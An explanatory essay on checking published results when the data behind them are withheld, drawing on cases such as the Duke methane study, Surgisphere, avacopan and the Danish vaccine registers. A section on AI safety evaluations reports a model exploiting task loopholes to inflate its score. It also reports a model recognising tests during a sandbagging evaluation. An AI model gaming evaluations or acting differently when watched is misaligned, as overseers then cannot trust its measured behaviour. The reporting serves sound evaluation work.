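# Verifying published results when the data behind them are withheld

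## What it means to verify a published result

Verifying a published result means checking, from outside the team that produced it, whether the evidence behind the result exists and whether it supports the published figure. The checker may be an auditor, a regulator, a journal or an outside evaluator. Checking is easiest when the team shares its raw data, the original records used to compute the result, before anyone cleaned, coded or summarised them. Often the team does not share them, and the checker has only the published figure, perhaps some records of its own that do not match, and no way to find out why.

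In May 2011 researchers at Duke University published a study of private water wells near shale gas drilling sites. They had sampled 68 wells in five counties of Pennsylvania and New York and found high methane levels in those close to the drilling, according to *Hydrofracking Changes Water Wells* (2011), a report by the university's own news service, Duke Today. That November Michael Krancer, the head of Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection, complained to a congressional subcommittee that the team had "inexplicably declined" to share its data and sampling locations. The researchers denied this in *DEP* (2011), an op-ed in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They wrote that they had been calling and emailing Krancer for six months without an answer, that the law forbade both sides to release a homeowner's results without permission, and that they had offered to evaluate the data jointly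 in a way that hid names and places. This account of the dispute, including the quotation from Krancer, comes from the researchers' op-ed. Whoever is right about the request, a department that does not know which wells the team sampled cannot compare the team's readings with its own.

### From the well to the printed figure

A published figure comes from several steps. Someone first makes a record about a site or a person, such as a lab reading for a well or a chart entry for a patient. Staff copy, clean and code many such records into a dataset, an analyst runs a computation on it, and the authors publish the result. Mistakes and fraud can enter at any step, and every later step can still be done correctly.

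A study site or participant may not exist, or may not be what the paper describes. Such doubts arose over a study of hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, that *The Lancet* published in May 2020. The study used a database from Surgisphere, a Chicago company, and covered more than 96,000 covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals, according to TRT World's *Study on safety of malaria drugs for coronavirus retracted*. The paper named none of the hospitals, and its authors turned down a request for the names, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19*, a report on an open letter from 146 researchers. The database showed 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April, while Johns Hopkins University had counted 67 in the whole country. Surgisphere's founder said that a hospital in Asia had been included in the Australian group by accident, which would be an error in coding the data. *The Guardian* then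 found that Surgisphere did not work with several Australian hospitals, which suggests a problem with the source of the data. (Both the figures and the explanations appear in RACGP's *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*, a news item from Australia's college of general practitioners.) The mismatch in deaths alone could not have shown which kind of problem it was.

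The original record can be wrong even when the site is real. An instrument may drift out of calibration, gas may escape from a sample bottle before anyone seals it, or a nurse may write down the wrong dose. Nobody can correct such an error from the dataset, because it contains only what was recorded.

Somebody has to make judgements when turning the first records into a dataset, and nine such judgements were central to a recent drug case. Avacopan, which Amgen sells as Tavneos, treats a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Its main trial had 331 patients, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Tavneos* page. The agency found, as BioSpace's *Pressure piles on Amgen after EU pulls Tavneos* reported, that the developer's staff saw unblinded results after the trial database was locked and learned that the drug had not proved superior at week 52. It also found that people who knew the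 treatment outcomes then reassessed nine patients, and that rerunning the analysis changed the result from non-significant to significant. Geddes, in *Tavneos*, a summary for a British patient charity, adds that five of the nine changed status at week 52, all in the avacopan group. Amgen, which bought the developer in 2022, refused an American request to withdraw the drug and has asked for a hearing.

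The analysis can fail because of a bug, or because the whole result depends on a choice that looks reasonable. The open letter about the *Lancet* paper, for instance, criticized its inadequate adjustment for confounders, the other differences between patients that might explain who died. The published account can also misdescribe what the team did. The report on the avacopan trial stated that the team had followed the unblinding process in its protocol.

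### Four checks

Rerunning the analysis means running the team's own code on its dataset to see whether the published figure comes out. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this reproducibility and in many cases expects near bitwise agreement. Rerunning tests only the final stage of the research, from dataset to published figure, and it won't catch a bug in the code because the bug will recur.

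In a reanalysis, other people analyze the original data again, writing their own code and choosing their own exclusions and adjustments. They can expose a bug or a conclusion that depends on a single choice, but they still assume the dataset is accurate.

Source verification compares the dataset with the sites, people, documents or logs from which it came. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office do this in two directions, as the office's guide *Assessing Data Reliability* describes. Tracing database entries back to the source documents reveals entries that don't belong or were typed wrongly, while tracing documents forward to the database reveals cases that were left out. A random sample is usually enough. If one record in ten is false, a checker who traces 20 random records from a large file has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one false record. Withholding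 data impedes this check more than any other, because the checker needs the names and addresses.

Replication asks the same question again with newly collected data, without using the original records. It tests the claim about the world, but a failed replication is hard to interpret. The National Academies committee warns that two studies can disagree even when neither contains a mistake, and that whether a result has been replicated may be a matter of degree. The new data may also overlap with the old. Duke's follow-up study covered 141 Pennsylvania homes, but NRDC, a campaign group, acknowledges in its summary, *New Study Confirms, Yet Again, Higher Rates of Methane Contamination*, that 60 of them came from the earlier study. Only the other 81 homes count as replication, and the same university studied them.

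A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a researcher invents methane readings for 60 wells, averaging 18 milligrams per litre for the 30 near drilling and 3 for the 30 farther away. The paper reports a sixfold difference, and a checker who reruns the code gets the same figure. An analyst who uses medians or drops the highest readings gets a ratio of five or seven, which still supports the conclusion. The fabrication comes to light only when someone visits ten of the addresses and finds no well at any of them. If the researcher happened to guess well, another team could sample 60 real wells and also find a sixfold difference. The replication would succeed, but the original dataset would still be worthless. Conversely, a researcher who took 60 real readings but misprinted the ratio as 9 instead of 6 would fail the rerun, even though site visits would confirm that the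 wells exist.

The *Lancet* paper's other authors seem to have recognized that they needed more than one check. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) says that, with the consent of Surgisphere's founder, they asked independent reviewers to establish where the database entries came from, confirm that the database was complete, and repeat the paper's analyses. Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, citing confidentiality, and the reviewers withdrew, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

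### The chain in an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether the safeguards around it hold. The model version is what is being measured, as a well or a patient would be in other studies. The measuring instrument includes the test questions and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and number of attempts. The raw data are the transcripts, which fully record each run's inputs, outputs and actions, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grading turns the transcripts into a dataset of passes and failures, which the evaluator uses to compute a score.

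| Part | What can go wrong | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version under test differs from the released one in its training, settings or safeguards | The developer; outside testers can usually query it but get no copy |
| Test questions | The answers were in the training data, or the task has no solution | Whoever wrote them; anyone, if the test is public |
| Harness | It lacks a tool, a memory feature or a budget that the model needs to succeed | Whoever ran the test |
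| Transcripts | Nobody reads them, and shortcuts or refusals go unnoticed | Whoever ran the test; the developer controls access to the written reasoning |
| Grading | The rubric rewards a loophole or rejects a correct answer | Whoever ran the test |
| Score | The summary leaves out discarded runs or the number of attempts | The public, usually through the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release |

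When a developer runs a test in-house, "whoever ran the test" is the developer, so an outsider sees little beyond the bottom row.

The version tested matters because testers often work on unfinished models. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers to the non-profit's questions, that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A score from an early checkpoint describes that checkpoint, and somebody has to show that it also holds for the released model.

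OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives figures for some of the other parts. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of cyber-attack skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then went through the runs and found successes in which the model had exploited a loophole instead of doing the task. Excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, a correction nobody could have made from the score alone.

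Transcripts can also cast doubt on a score without changing it. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being tested. None of the comparison runs showed signs that strong.

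The same four checks apply to AI model tests. A checker who has the graded transcripts can recompute the score, or reanalyze the result by grading the runs again. Source verification means comparing the transcripts with the logs of the machines that produced them, and the model version tested with the version on sale. Replication means doing new runs, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes two ways of doing this in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An assessor can repeat the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, or use its own methods. Repeating the tests may require a near-identical model version and complete documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult to achieve.

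Even a perfect repeat of an evaluation can give a different score, because models vary from run to run. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, it will score between about 12 and 28 in 95 out of 100 repeats. If a developer reports 20 and an assessor gets 26, the difference could be due to chance.

Most readers of a system card cannot verify its results. They simply have to trust what the laboratories report about their tests, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, so it proposes that third parties verify developers' claims through secure access to non-public information.

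### Confirmed, refuted, unverified

A result is confirmed if it held up when checked, refuted if it failed, and unverified if the checker could not make the necessary check. GAO auditors classify data in nearly the same way, as sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. Reliability is undetermined when, for example, auditors have little or no access to the source, or someone has deleted the original files. GAO's guide names private organisations and privacy concerns as likely causes. Auditors who want to use such data anyway must explain why and state the limits.

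Each verdict applies to a particular claim. European regulators refuted the claim that the avacopan trial, when analysed by the method in its protocol, had shown superiority at week 52. Whether avacopan works is a separate question. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre said it could no longer conclude that there "is, or has ever been, a valid demonstration" of effectiveness (quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), but a drug may work without such a demonstration.

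A published claim that nobody has checked should be treated as neither confirmed nor refuted. Suppose a regulator gives a claim a 60 percent chance of being true and has in mind a check that true claims pass 95 percent of the time and false ones 20 percent. If the claim passes, its probability rises to 0.57/0.65, or about 88 percent. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.03/0.35, or about 9 percent. If the team withholds the data and nobody runs the check, the probability stays at 60 percent, apart from whatever the refusal itself implies. Calling the claim confirmed would raise that probability by 28 points without evidence, and calling it refuted would lower it by 51.

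During the Surgisphere affair, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial because of the *Lancet* paper. This was a defensible precaution against an unchecked warning because the arm could resume, and it later did. French officials stopped hospitals from using the drug. Science Focus' *Hydroxychloroquine* reported that within two weeks *The Lancet* had attached an "expression of concern", which marks a paper as doubtful while the questions are still open. The paper was then retracted, which people can easily mistake for proof that its findings were false.

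A second retraction, the same day, shows the mistake. *The New England Journal of Medicine* withdrew a paper based on the same database. The American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020) reports that, according to the paper's authors, not all of them had access to the raw data and no outside auditor could get it. The paper had found common blood pressure drugs safe for covid-19 patients. Some other studies had reached the same conclusion, so it may well have been right even though the dataset was unverified. Two weeks after the retractions, the World Health Organization dropped hydroxychloroquine because new data suggested that it did not work, as Offord reported in *WHO Halts Hydroxychloroquine Testing Over Safety Concerns*. The new data answered that question without Surgisphere's records, and did not show whether those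 records were genuine.

In Pennsylvania, Krancer had called the Duke paper "biased science by biased researchers", if the op-ed quotes him correctly. He spoke as if the paper had been refuted, but his complaint was that he had not seen the data. He could fairly have said that his department was unable to confirm the result. The researchers cited peer review and a federal panel that had called their work credible, but neither is equivalent to visiting the wells.

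## Why data are withheld, and from whom

Krancer was asking the Duke team to give its well locations to his department, a much smaller request than asking the team to publish them. Giving data to a qualified checker carries less risk than releasing them to the public. A qualified checker has the skill to test the result and has accepted a duty, enforceable by contract or law, to keep the data secret. A good reason for withholding data from the public may be a poor reason for withholding them from a qualified checker, and people who withhold data often explain only why they can't publish them.

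### The wells near the gas drilling

The Duke researchers cited the homeowners' privacy. In their op-ed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, they wrote that they had started contacting every homeowner in the study for permission to make the results public. Some had agreed, and the team planned to release the data once everyone had answered. They also proposed a partnership in which Duke and the department would share all their data. The op-ed quotes Krancer as saying that declining his request "raises credibility questions". He had a better claim to the addresses than a curious reader did, because if the methane was real, his department needed to know which homes' water to test.

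The researchers' offer to share everything is hard to reconcile with their offer of a joint evaluation that hid the locations. Given how they described the law, they would probably have needed the homeowners' consent to tell the department the locations. They could have asked each homeowner whether the department alone could see the result, and some who refused publication might have agreed.

The gas industry was withholding records too. Critics had faulted the Duke study for lacking baseline data, meaning tests of the water before drilling began. ProPublica's *Gas Drilling Companies Hold Data Needed by Researchers to Assess Risk* (2011) pointed out that drilling companies had such data. Hanger (2011), who had run the Pennsylvania department before Krancer, thought the study had both value and flaws. He criticized the researchers for publishing energy policy recommendations alongside it but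 supported their call for joint follow-up research.

Blurring the locations would not have solved the problem, because the finding was about how close each water well was to drilling. If the team had rounded coordinates to a tenth of a degree, a Pennsylvania well could have been anywhere in a block of about 11 by 8 kilometres. A table of each water well's methane reading and its distance from the nearest gas well, rounded to the nearest hundred metres, would reveal much less about the address and still allow a reanalysis. But the checker would have to take the distances on trust.

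Releasing data only for the homeowners who consent would not expose invented wells, because an invented well has no owner to give consent. Suppose 45 of the 68 agree. The department could visit those 45 wells, but any invented ones would be among the other 23. There is no sign that the Duke team invented any, but to rule it out, someone sworn to secrecy would have to confirm that the other 23 homeowners and their wells exist.

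### What each ground protects

Withholding data for privacy keeps others from learning facts about the people in them, such as a diagnosis. Removing names is often not enough. In a town of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 71 percent share their sex and exact date of birth with nobody else. Anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could probably find that neighbour's row in the file. If the file gives only the year of birth, about 125 people fit each description. Replacing names with codes and birth dates with birth years therefore does much to protect privacy, provided that the other columns don't single people out. A checker who has agreed to keep the data confidential can usually see more, since the people most likely to misuse the information are neighbours, employers and insurers.

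If the consent form promised participants that only the research team would see their answers, showing the answers to an auditor breaks that promise, even if the auditor never tells anyone. Researchers can go back and ask participants for permission, as the Duke team did, and they can mention auditors in their next consent form.

Some participants face violence if others learn that they took part, as in household surveys of deaths in wartime Iraq. Even an honest checker may get someone killed, because a stranger who visits a house to confirm an interview draws attention to it, and soldiers can seize the checker's list at a roadblock. Researchers can therefore have good reason to withhold addresses from everybody. That reason does not apply to the questionnaires with identifying details removed, or to the procedure for choosing streets.

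Exact locations are sometimes withheld to stop collectors from digging up rare orchids or looters from robbing archaeological sites. Publishing a ten-kilometre square instead of a point is usually enough to protect a site, and a botanist who has agreed to keep it secret can safely have the exact coordinates. Giving them to a regulator may be riskier if a public-records law could force it to release them. Owners of named premises, such as clinics or farms, more often fear bad publicity or protests. A checker given a confidential list of Surgisphere's hospitals could have telephoned them to ask whether they had supplied data.

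A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A drug company can share patients' outcomes without revealing its manufacturing process. A checker who does not work for a rival and has signed a confidentiality agreement poses little threat to the secret, though in a narrow field it may be hard to find an expert who has never advised a rival.

Hazardous information, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious, would help a reader cause serious harm. Nobody can take it back once it is out, and every additional holder adds risk. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3 percent with three checkers and about 40 percent with fifty. That is a reason to have few checkers and to control where they read the information, but seldom a reason to have none. The public version can omit the steps needed to repeat the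 dangerous work and still report how many attempts succeeded. AI companies cite the risk of releasing hazardous information as one reason for redacting passages from safety reports before publication.

Examiners keep test questions secret so that future candidates can't learn the answers in advance. They keep questions for AI models secret for the same reason, because developers train the models on large amounts of public text. An examiner can publish a random tenth of the questions and retire those from use. A checker who neither coaches candidates nor trains models can read all the questions.

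Finally, researchers who spent years collecting data want to publish the findings first. Their claim to priority is fair but temporary, and after they publish a paper, the claim covers only the data they have not yet used in one. A checker who agrees to report only on the published result does not compete with them for new findings.

### The Danish aluminium study

In July 2025 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study of aluminium salts, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. The researchers used Danish registers to follow 1.2 million children born over more than two decades. They found no association between the aluminium in early childhood vaccines and 50 conditions, including allergies and autism, according to Live Science's *Prominent medical journal refuses RFK's call to retract a vaccine study*. TimesLIVE's *Medical journal rejects Kennedy’s call for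 retraction of vaccine study* (2025) reported that the Danish government funded the work.

On 1 August, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, demanded a retraction. In *Flawed Science, Bought Conclusions*, he accused the researchers of designing the study to find no harm. He also complained that they had not shared the raw data. Danish privacy regulations prevented this, according to the paper. Kennedy wanted the researchers to ask the Danish government to waive the law and give scientists worldwide full access.

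The journal refused to retract the vaccine study. According to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted*, the journal's editor, Christine Laine, wrote that retraction requires documented misconduct or serious errors that invalidate the findings, and that neither had occurred. The senior author, Anders Hviid of Denmark's Statens Serum Institut, answered that releasing the raw data would be illegal.

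Kennedy could make most of his criticisms without the raw data. He objected, for example, that the researchers had not compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children. They replied that only 15,200 children, or 1.2 percent, had received no aluminium-containing vaccine before age two, too few for a precise comparison. They had instead compared children by aluminium dose, from 0 to 4.5 milligrams, and acknowledged that this did not test whether any exposure at all raised the risk. He also objected that they had left out children who died before age two. They said most of the disorders could not be reliably diagnosed before that age, and that counting outcomes from 14 months gave similar results. Someone with the individual records could test that reply by trying other cut-off ages.

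Kennedy also complained that no table showed how many children in each exposure group had received each diagnosis. If he was right, the authors could have added one without compromising privacy, because such a table describes groups. They would only have had to merge or hide cells containing a handful of children. The SGEM (2025), an emergency-medicine education project, called his article seriously flawed but listed the lack of raw data sharing among his few partially valid concerns.

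The raw data are closed to the public, but thousands of people outside the study team can work with Danish register data. *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025), a conference abstract, reports more than 500 authorised institutions and 4,000 active users. Statistics Denmark's *Authorisation of institutions* allows universities, government agencies, charitable foundations, interest organisations and some companies to apply if they are in the Danish Realm. Each needs a manager who takes responsibility and at least three people with experience of handling large datasets. An institution that doesn't qualify can commission Statistics Denmark's consultants to do the analysis.

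Foreign researchers need a Danish partner to use Danish microdata. Statistics Denmark's *The Danish System for Access to Micro Data* (2014) says that they can get access if they are affiliated with an authorised Danish institution. For the national health registers, the Danish Health Data Authority's *Research Services* similarly advises researchers abroad to work with a Danish research institution that can take legal responsibility for the data.

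The users see pseudonymised records, with codes in place of identities, on machines that Statistics Denmark controls. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* forbids them to copy or photograph the data, show the screen to a colleague from another project, or try to identify anyone, including themselves. GÉANT's *Denmark* (2026) describes a new connection that lets researchers use the country's high-performance computers while the data stay under Statistics Denmark's control.

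An American epidemiologist who doubted the aluminium study could therefore seek to reanalyze the data with a Danish partner, a route that Kennedy's article did not mention. Privacy justifies withholding a public file but not refusing a reanalysis under these rules. Kennedy's complaint still has some merit, because the epidemiologist would depend on a Danish institution's willingness to help and could not take the records home for colleagues to examine. Denmark has reason to restrict access to the records, since a duty of secrecy does little to protect them if nobody can enforce it. It is cautious even with Greenland, which is part of the Danish realm. Because the European Commission has not decided that Greenland's data protection is adequate, only public institutions there can obtain authorisation, and they need transfer agreements.

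The ban on identifying people also prevents an ordinary user from checking the data against their source, because the user can't trace a coded row to the child's medical chart. Someone with other permissions can, and Kennedy cites an example. In 2017, by his account, Holt and colleagues compared a Danish register with children's medical records and found that vaccinations in the records were often missing from the register. The aluminium study used the same register to measure exposure. Large gaps would weaken the study, because some children would have received more aluminium than the researchers counted. But Holt and colleagues found the gaps without anyone making the records public.

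### The risedronate codes

Procter & Gamble withheld data from a scientist whose name it was putting on the results. Baty (2005) reconstructed the dispute from emails and interviews in *When access to data is a real bone of contention*. The scientist, Aubrey Blumsohn, was a senior lecturer in a bone research unit at Sheffield University, which the company was paying to study its osteoporosis drug risedronate. A rival drug, alendronate, slowed bone breakdown and renewal more. The unit's earlier work suggested that this might not matter, because slowing them beyond a certain threshold did not further reduce the risk of fractures.

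Company staff had done all the analyses behind one presentation of that work. In May 2002 the unit's head, Richard Eastell, asked the company to let the academics run their own, so that they could say they had reached the same results independently. The company's statistician, Ian Barton, saw no need to do this "just to make a few people happy". Another manager, Mike Manhart, conceded it would add credibility, but said the company had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the trial databases and the industry would lose a chance to show it could be a true scientific partner. A 2003 paper by Eastell, a Sheffield colleague and two company employees nevertheless stated that all the authors had full access to the data. The colleague, Rosemary Hannon, told Baty she had not seen all the data and had not asked to.

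By late 2002 Blumsohn had made several thousand measurements on patients' blood and urine for a new study. He gave the company his results and, he says, asked for two sets of codes in return. The randomisation codes would show which patients had taken the drug and which a placebo, and the event codes would show who had broken a bone. Without them he could not connect his measurements to any outcome. By April 2003 he still did not have the codes, but the company had submitted two conference abstracts with him as lead author. A third followed. When he asked for a better feel for the data before writing papers, Barton called this a distraction and worried that competitors would publish first.

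In July 2003 the company let Blumsohn visit its offices to discuss the data, and Barton then sent him more statistics. Blumsohn noticed that the scale of an important graph left 40 percent of the data off the page. He told Barton that claiming a threshold was not reasonable, and that the data might even support the opposite conclusion. In November the company produced a summary that restored the missing points and no longer mentioned a threshold.

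The company had a real interest in protecting its data, since it had paid for the trials and a rival could have used the databases. But Blumsohn was working under contract and could have signed a secrecy agreement. The codes he wanted required no names, only a patient number, the treatment and whether a fracture occurred, so the company could have withheld the rest of the database. Barton's fear of being beaten to publication was a poor reason to refuse a co-author, who would also have wanted to publish first. Manhart's remark about partnership concerned the industry's reputation, which does not justify secrecy.

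The company disputes that it refused Blumsohn access. It told Baty that Blumsohn had not been an investigator in the original trials, that it had given him the raw clinical data relevant to everything published in his name, and that he could request extra analyses and had done so. Its statisticians usually ran such analyses for outside researchers, which it called standard industry practice. Blumsohn maintained that he still could not verify all the conclusions. It is unclear from Baty's account exactly which files Blumsohn received. But running analyses on request is a weak substitute for access, because researchers can only request analyses they have thought of, and someone who doesn't know that 40 percent of the points are missing from a graph won't ask to see them.

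In December 2004 Eastell told Blumsohn that under industry guidelines there was no access to the data, and that he would have to sign a statement of "full agreement" with the work to be a co-author. When Baty's article appeared in November 2005, no further paper had come out. Sheffield had suspended Blumsohn, and he faced disciplinary action for discussing his concerns with the newspaper. The university said it had repeatedly urged him to use its complaints procedures and had never received a substantive complaint. Blumsohn said he had wanted legal support to challenge the company directly.

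## Checking a published result against other records and against itself

Someone who cannot get the raw data can still compare the result with other records of the same events and test whether the published figures are consistent with one another. Krancer's department had its own readings from Pennsylvania's water wells, and Surgisphere's critics had official death counts. Comparisons like these nearly always turn up differences, most of which have ordinary causes, such as a different cut-off date.

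### Reconciling two lists

Reconciliation means explaining, item by item, why two sets of records of the same thing differ. Suppose a state register lists 40 oil spills in a county, and a university study reports 62 at sites the researchers won't disclose. An official may suspect the researchers of making up 22 spills, and a campaigner may suspect the state of hiding them, but the totals alone don't show that either is right.

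The checker first makes sure that both lists count the same thing. The register may leave out spills under 100 litres, while the researchers counted every stain they found. The register may cover one calendar year and the study eighteen months. If a burst pipeline left three pools of oil, the state may have entered one spill and the researchers three. So the checker recounts both lists using one definition of a spill, one area, one period and one unit. The researchers can help without naming any site by breaking down their total by size and month.

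Next, the checker estimates what each source misses. Companies don't report every spill, and researchers can't find spills that have already been cleaned up. The checker then matches entries for the same spill by place, date and volume, and investigates the rest. A spill found only in the study could be one the company never reported, one the state entered under the wrong date, a duplicate or an invention. Visiting a random sample of the unmatched sites is a good way to find out. Entries found only in the register also need explaining, since the researchers may have missed spills in places they claimed to have searched. The same steps apply to any two sources that disagree, including a developer and an outside evaluator who report different scores for one AI model.

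Matching produces a number that the two totals can't supply. Say the lists still have 40 and 62 entries after the recount, and call the number of spills on both lists *m*. Ecologists who catch, mark and release fish, then fish the same lake again, use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish there are. Their formula, the Chapman estimate, also works for spills:

estimated total = (41 × 63)/(*m* + 1) − 1

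The 41 and 63 are the lengths of the lists plus one, an adjustment that reduces bias in small samples and avoids division by zero. If the researchers found 35 of the register's 40 spills, or seven in eight, they probably found about the same share of all the spills in the county. The 62 spills they found would then be seven-eighths of a total of about 71. If they found only 5 of the 40, they probably found about one in eight of the county's spills, so the total would be several hundred.

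| Spills on both lists (*m*) | Estimated total | Share on the register | Share in the study | Spills on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 71 | 57% | 88% | about 4 |
| 20 | 122 | 33% | 51% | about 40 |
| 5 | 430 | 9% | 14% | about 330 |

If the two lists share 35 spills, the study is nearly complete and the state should find out why its register misses more than two spills in five. If they share only 5, either the county has hundreds of spills that nobody has recorded, or many of the entries on one list aren't spills. The totals are 40 and 62 in both cases, so the state needs the overlap, *m*, to interpret the mismatch, and it can't work out *m* while the researchers withhold the sites. The researchers could count the matches themselves and publish only *m*, but the state would have to trust their count unless they used a technique for proving the overlap without revealing the sites.

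The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a spill neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real lists often break this assumption, because companies are more likely to report big spills beside roads and researchers are more likely to find them. Suppose the county had 400 spills, 40 of them large. The register has 30 of the large ones and 10 small ones, and the study has 32 large and 30 small. If the overlap within each size group is due to chance, the lists share about 24 large spills and one small one. With *m* at 25, the formula gives 98, about a quarter of the true number. If the researchers had instead searched mainly where the state had no reports, the estimate would be too high.

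The matching also has to be correct. If the true overlap is 35 but wrong dates and rounded coordinates cause the checker to miss 15 of the pairs, the estimate rises from 71 to 122. Invented entries inflate it too. If 20 of the study's 62 spills were fictitious and the other 42 included 35 from the register, the estimate should be 48, but the checker would still get 71. A small overlap makes the estimate imprecise even when every assumption holds. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 3 spills when *m* is 35 and about 143 when *m* is 5.

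### Surgisphere's Australian patients

An honest study can report more spills than a register, because registers miss spills. But five hospitals can't have more deaths than the whole country if the national count is complete. The Correspondent's *The hydroxychloroquine scandal* reports that Australian researchers noticed Surgisphere had recorded 73 deaths at five hospitals when the official national count was 67. They didn't need the hospitals' names to compare the two figures. A reporting delay might explain the six extra deaths, but it would hardly explain why five hospitals accounted for every covid-19 death in Australia.

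The African figures were suspicious for a similar reason. Watson and colleagues (2020) wrote in their *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* that the data implied Surgisphere's hospitals had treated nearly 25 percent of the continent's covid-19 cases and seen 40 percent of its deaths. These hospitals would also have needed electronic monitoring that could detect an abnormal heart rhythm lasting six seconds. This was unlikely but not impossible. If the official counts had missed many cases, the hospitals' true share would have been smaller.

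After Surgisphere blamed a misclassified hospital, *The Lancet* corrected the paper. The BMJ reported that the number of Australian patients fell from 609 to 63, while the number of Asian patients rose from 7,555 to 8,101. Both changes were 546 patients, so the arithmetic was right, and the correction removed the obvious conflict with the Australian count. The journal said the findings had not changed. James Watson, the Oxford statistician who organised the letter, objected that the correction dealt with only one of the letter's ten concerns. No one outside the company had seen evidence that the hospital existed.

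In StatsChat's *Chloroquine, yet again* (2020), the statistician Thomas Lumley explained why Australia was the best place to check the database, even though its patients made up less than a thousandth of it. The country had few cases and a concentrated population, so a checker would have to call only a few hospitals. Journalists at *The Guardian* called five in Melbourne and two in Sydney. The newspaper said that Surgisphere could not have reached its Australian numbers without these hospitals, but all seven said they had no part in the database and had never heard of the company. The journalists could check the sources even though the names were withheld, because there were so few candidates. The same method would not have worked in North America, which supplied two-thirds of the data.

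A hospital spokesperson may not know about every data agreement, though seven such mistakes in a row would be surprising. An audit could have settled the matter, but Lumley thought it would be worth little unless the auditor chose a sample of hospitals and confirmed that each had taken part, and ideally also compared some entries with the hospitals' own records. Surgisphere had promised an audit within "strict boundaries" set by its data agreements, and it had already cited those agreements as a reason not to name hospitals. After it refused to hand over the full dataset, its three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", as MyJoyOnline reported.

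The same article describes a third paper that used the database, a preprint reporting that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced covid-19 deaths. The preprint disappeared from the internet, but by then it had encouraged several Latin American governments to authorise the drug.

The *Lancet* paper reported roughly 30 percent more deaths among patients on hydroxychloroquine. Results from the British RECOVERY trial soon provided a check. In that trial, 25.7 percent of 1,542 patients on the drug died within 28 days, against 23.5 percent of 3,132 patients on standard care, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet retracts hydroxychloroquine paper*. The difference was not statistically significant. An increase of 30 percent over standard care would have meant a death rate of about 31 percent. The patients and doses may have differed from those in the paper, but the trial is good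 evidence against harm on that scale.

### Violent deaths in Iraq

Nobody had a complete count of the dead in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, so a mismatch between sources was harder to interpret. In 2006 *The Lancet* published a survey led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University. His team reported interviewing 1,849 households in 47 clusters of neighbouring homes about deaths from the start of the war to June 2006. In *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, Spagat (2024) calculates that the survey's data imply 670,000 violent deaths. Spagat is a critic of the survey and has co-written a paper about Iraq Body Count, the source he prefers. But he supplies his code and tries carefully to reconcile the sources.

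The surveys had used different figures for Iraq's population, so Spagat applied a single series to all of them where he had the data. Iraq Body Count compiles only civilian deaths, mainly from media reports. The surveys did not separate civilians from combatants, so he added combatants to Iraq Body Count's figures. He then compared the sources over matching periods, including the Iraq Family Health Survey, a government study supported by the World Health Organization, and a later household survey. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) reports that later survey, which also asked people about deaths among their siblings.

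| Source | Violent deaths to mid-2006 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hagopian and colleagues, siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, before adjustment | 73,000 | not available |
| Iraq Body Count plus combatants | 77,000 | not a sample |
| Hagopian and colleagues, households | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, adjusted | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
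| Burnham's 2006 survey | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

Sampling error can't plausibly account for the gap between the last two rows, so at least one of these surveys must be badly wrong. The Family Health Survey interviewed five times as many households as Burnham's survey over the same period. A method designed for small samples in which a few clusters have most of the deaths lowers the bottom of the interval for Burnham's survey to about 290,000, still above the Family Health Survey's upper limit.

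Part of the excess comes from 24 violent deaths in one of Burnham's clusters, which the team counted although they were dated July 2006, after the survey period had ended. Each death in the sample represents about 2,000 in the country, so these 24 add roughly 50,000 to the estimate. Removing them still leaves 620,000.

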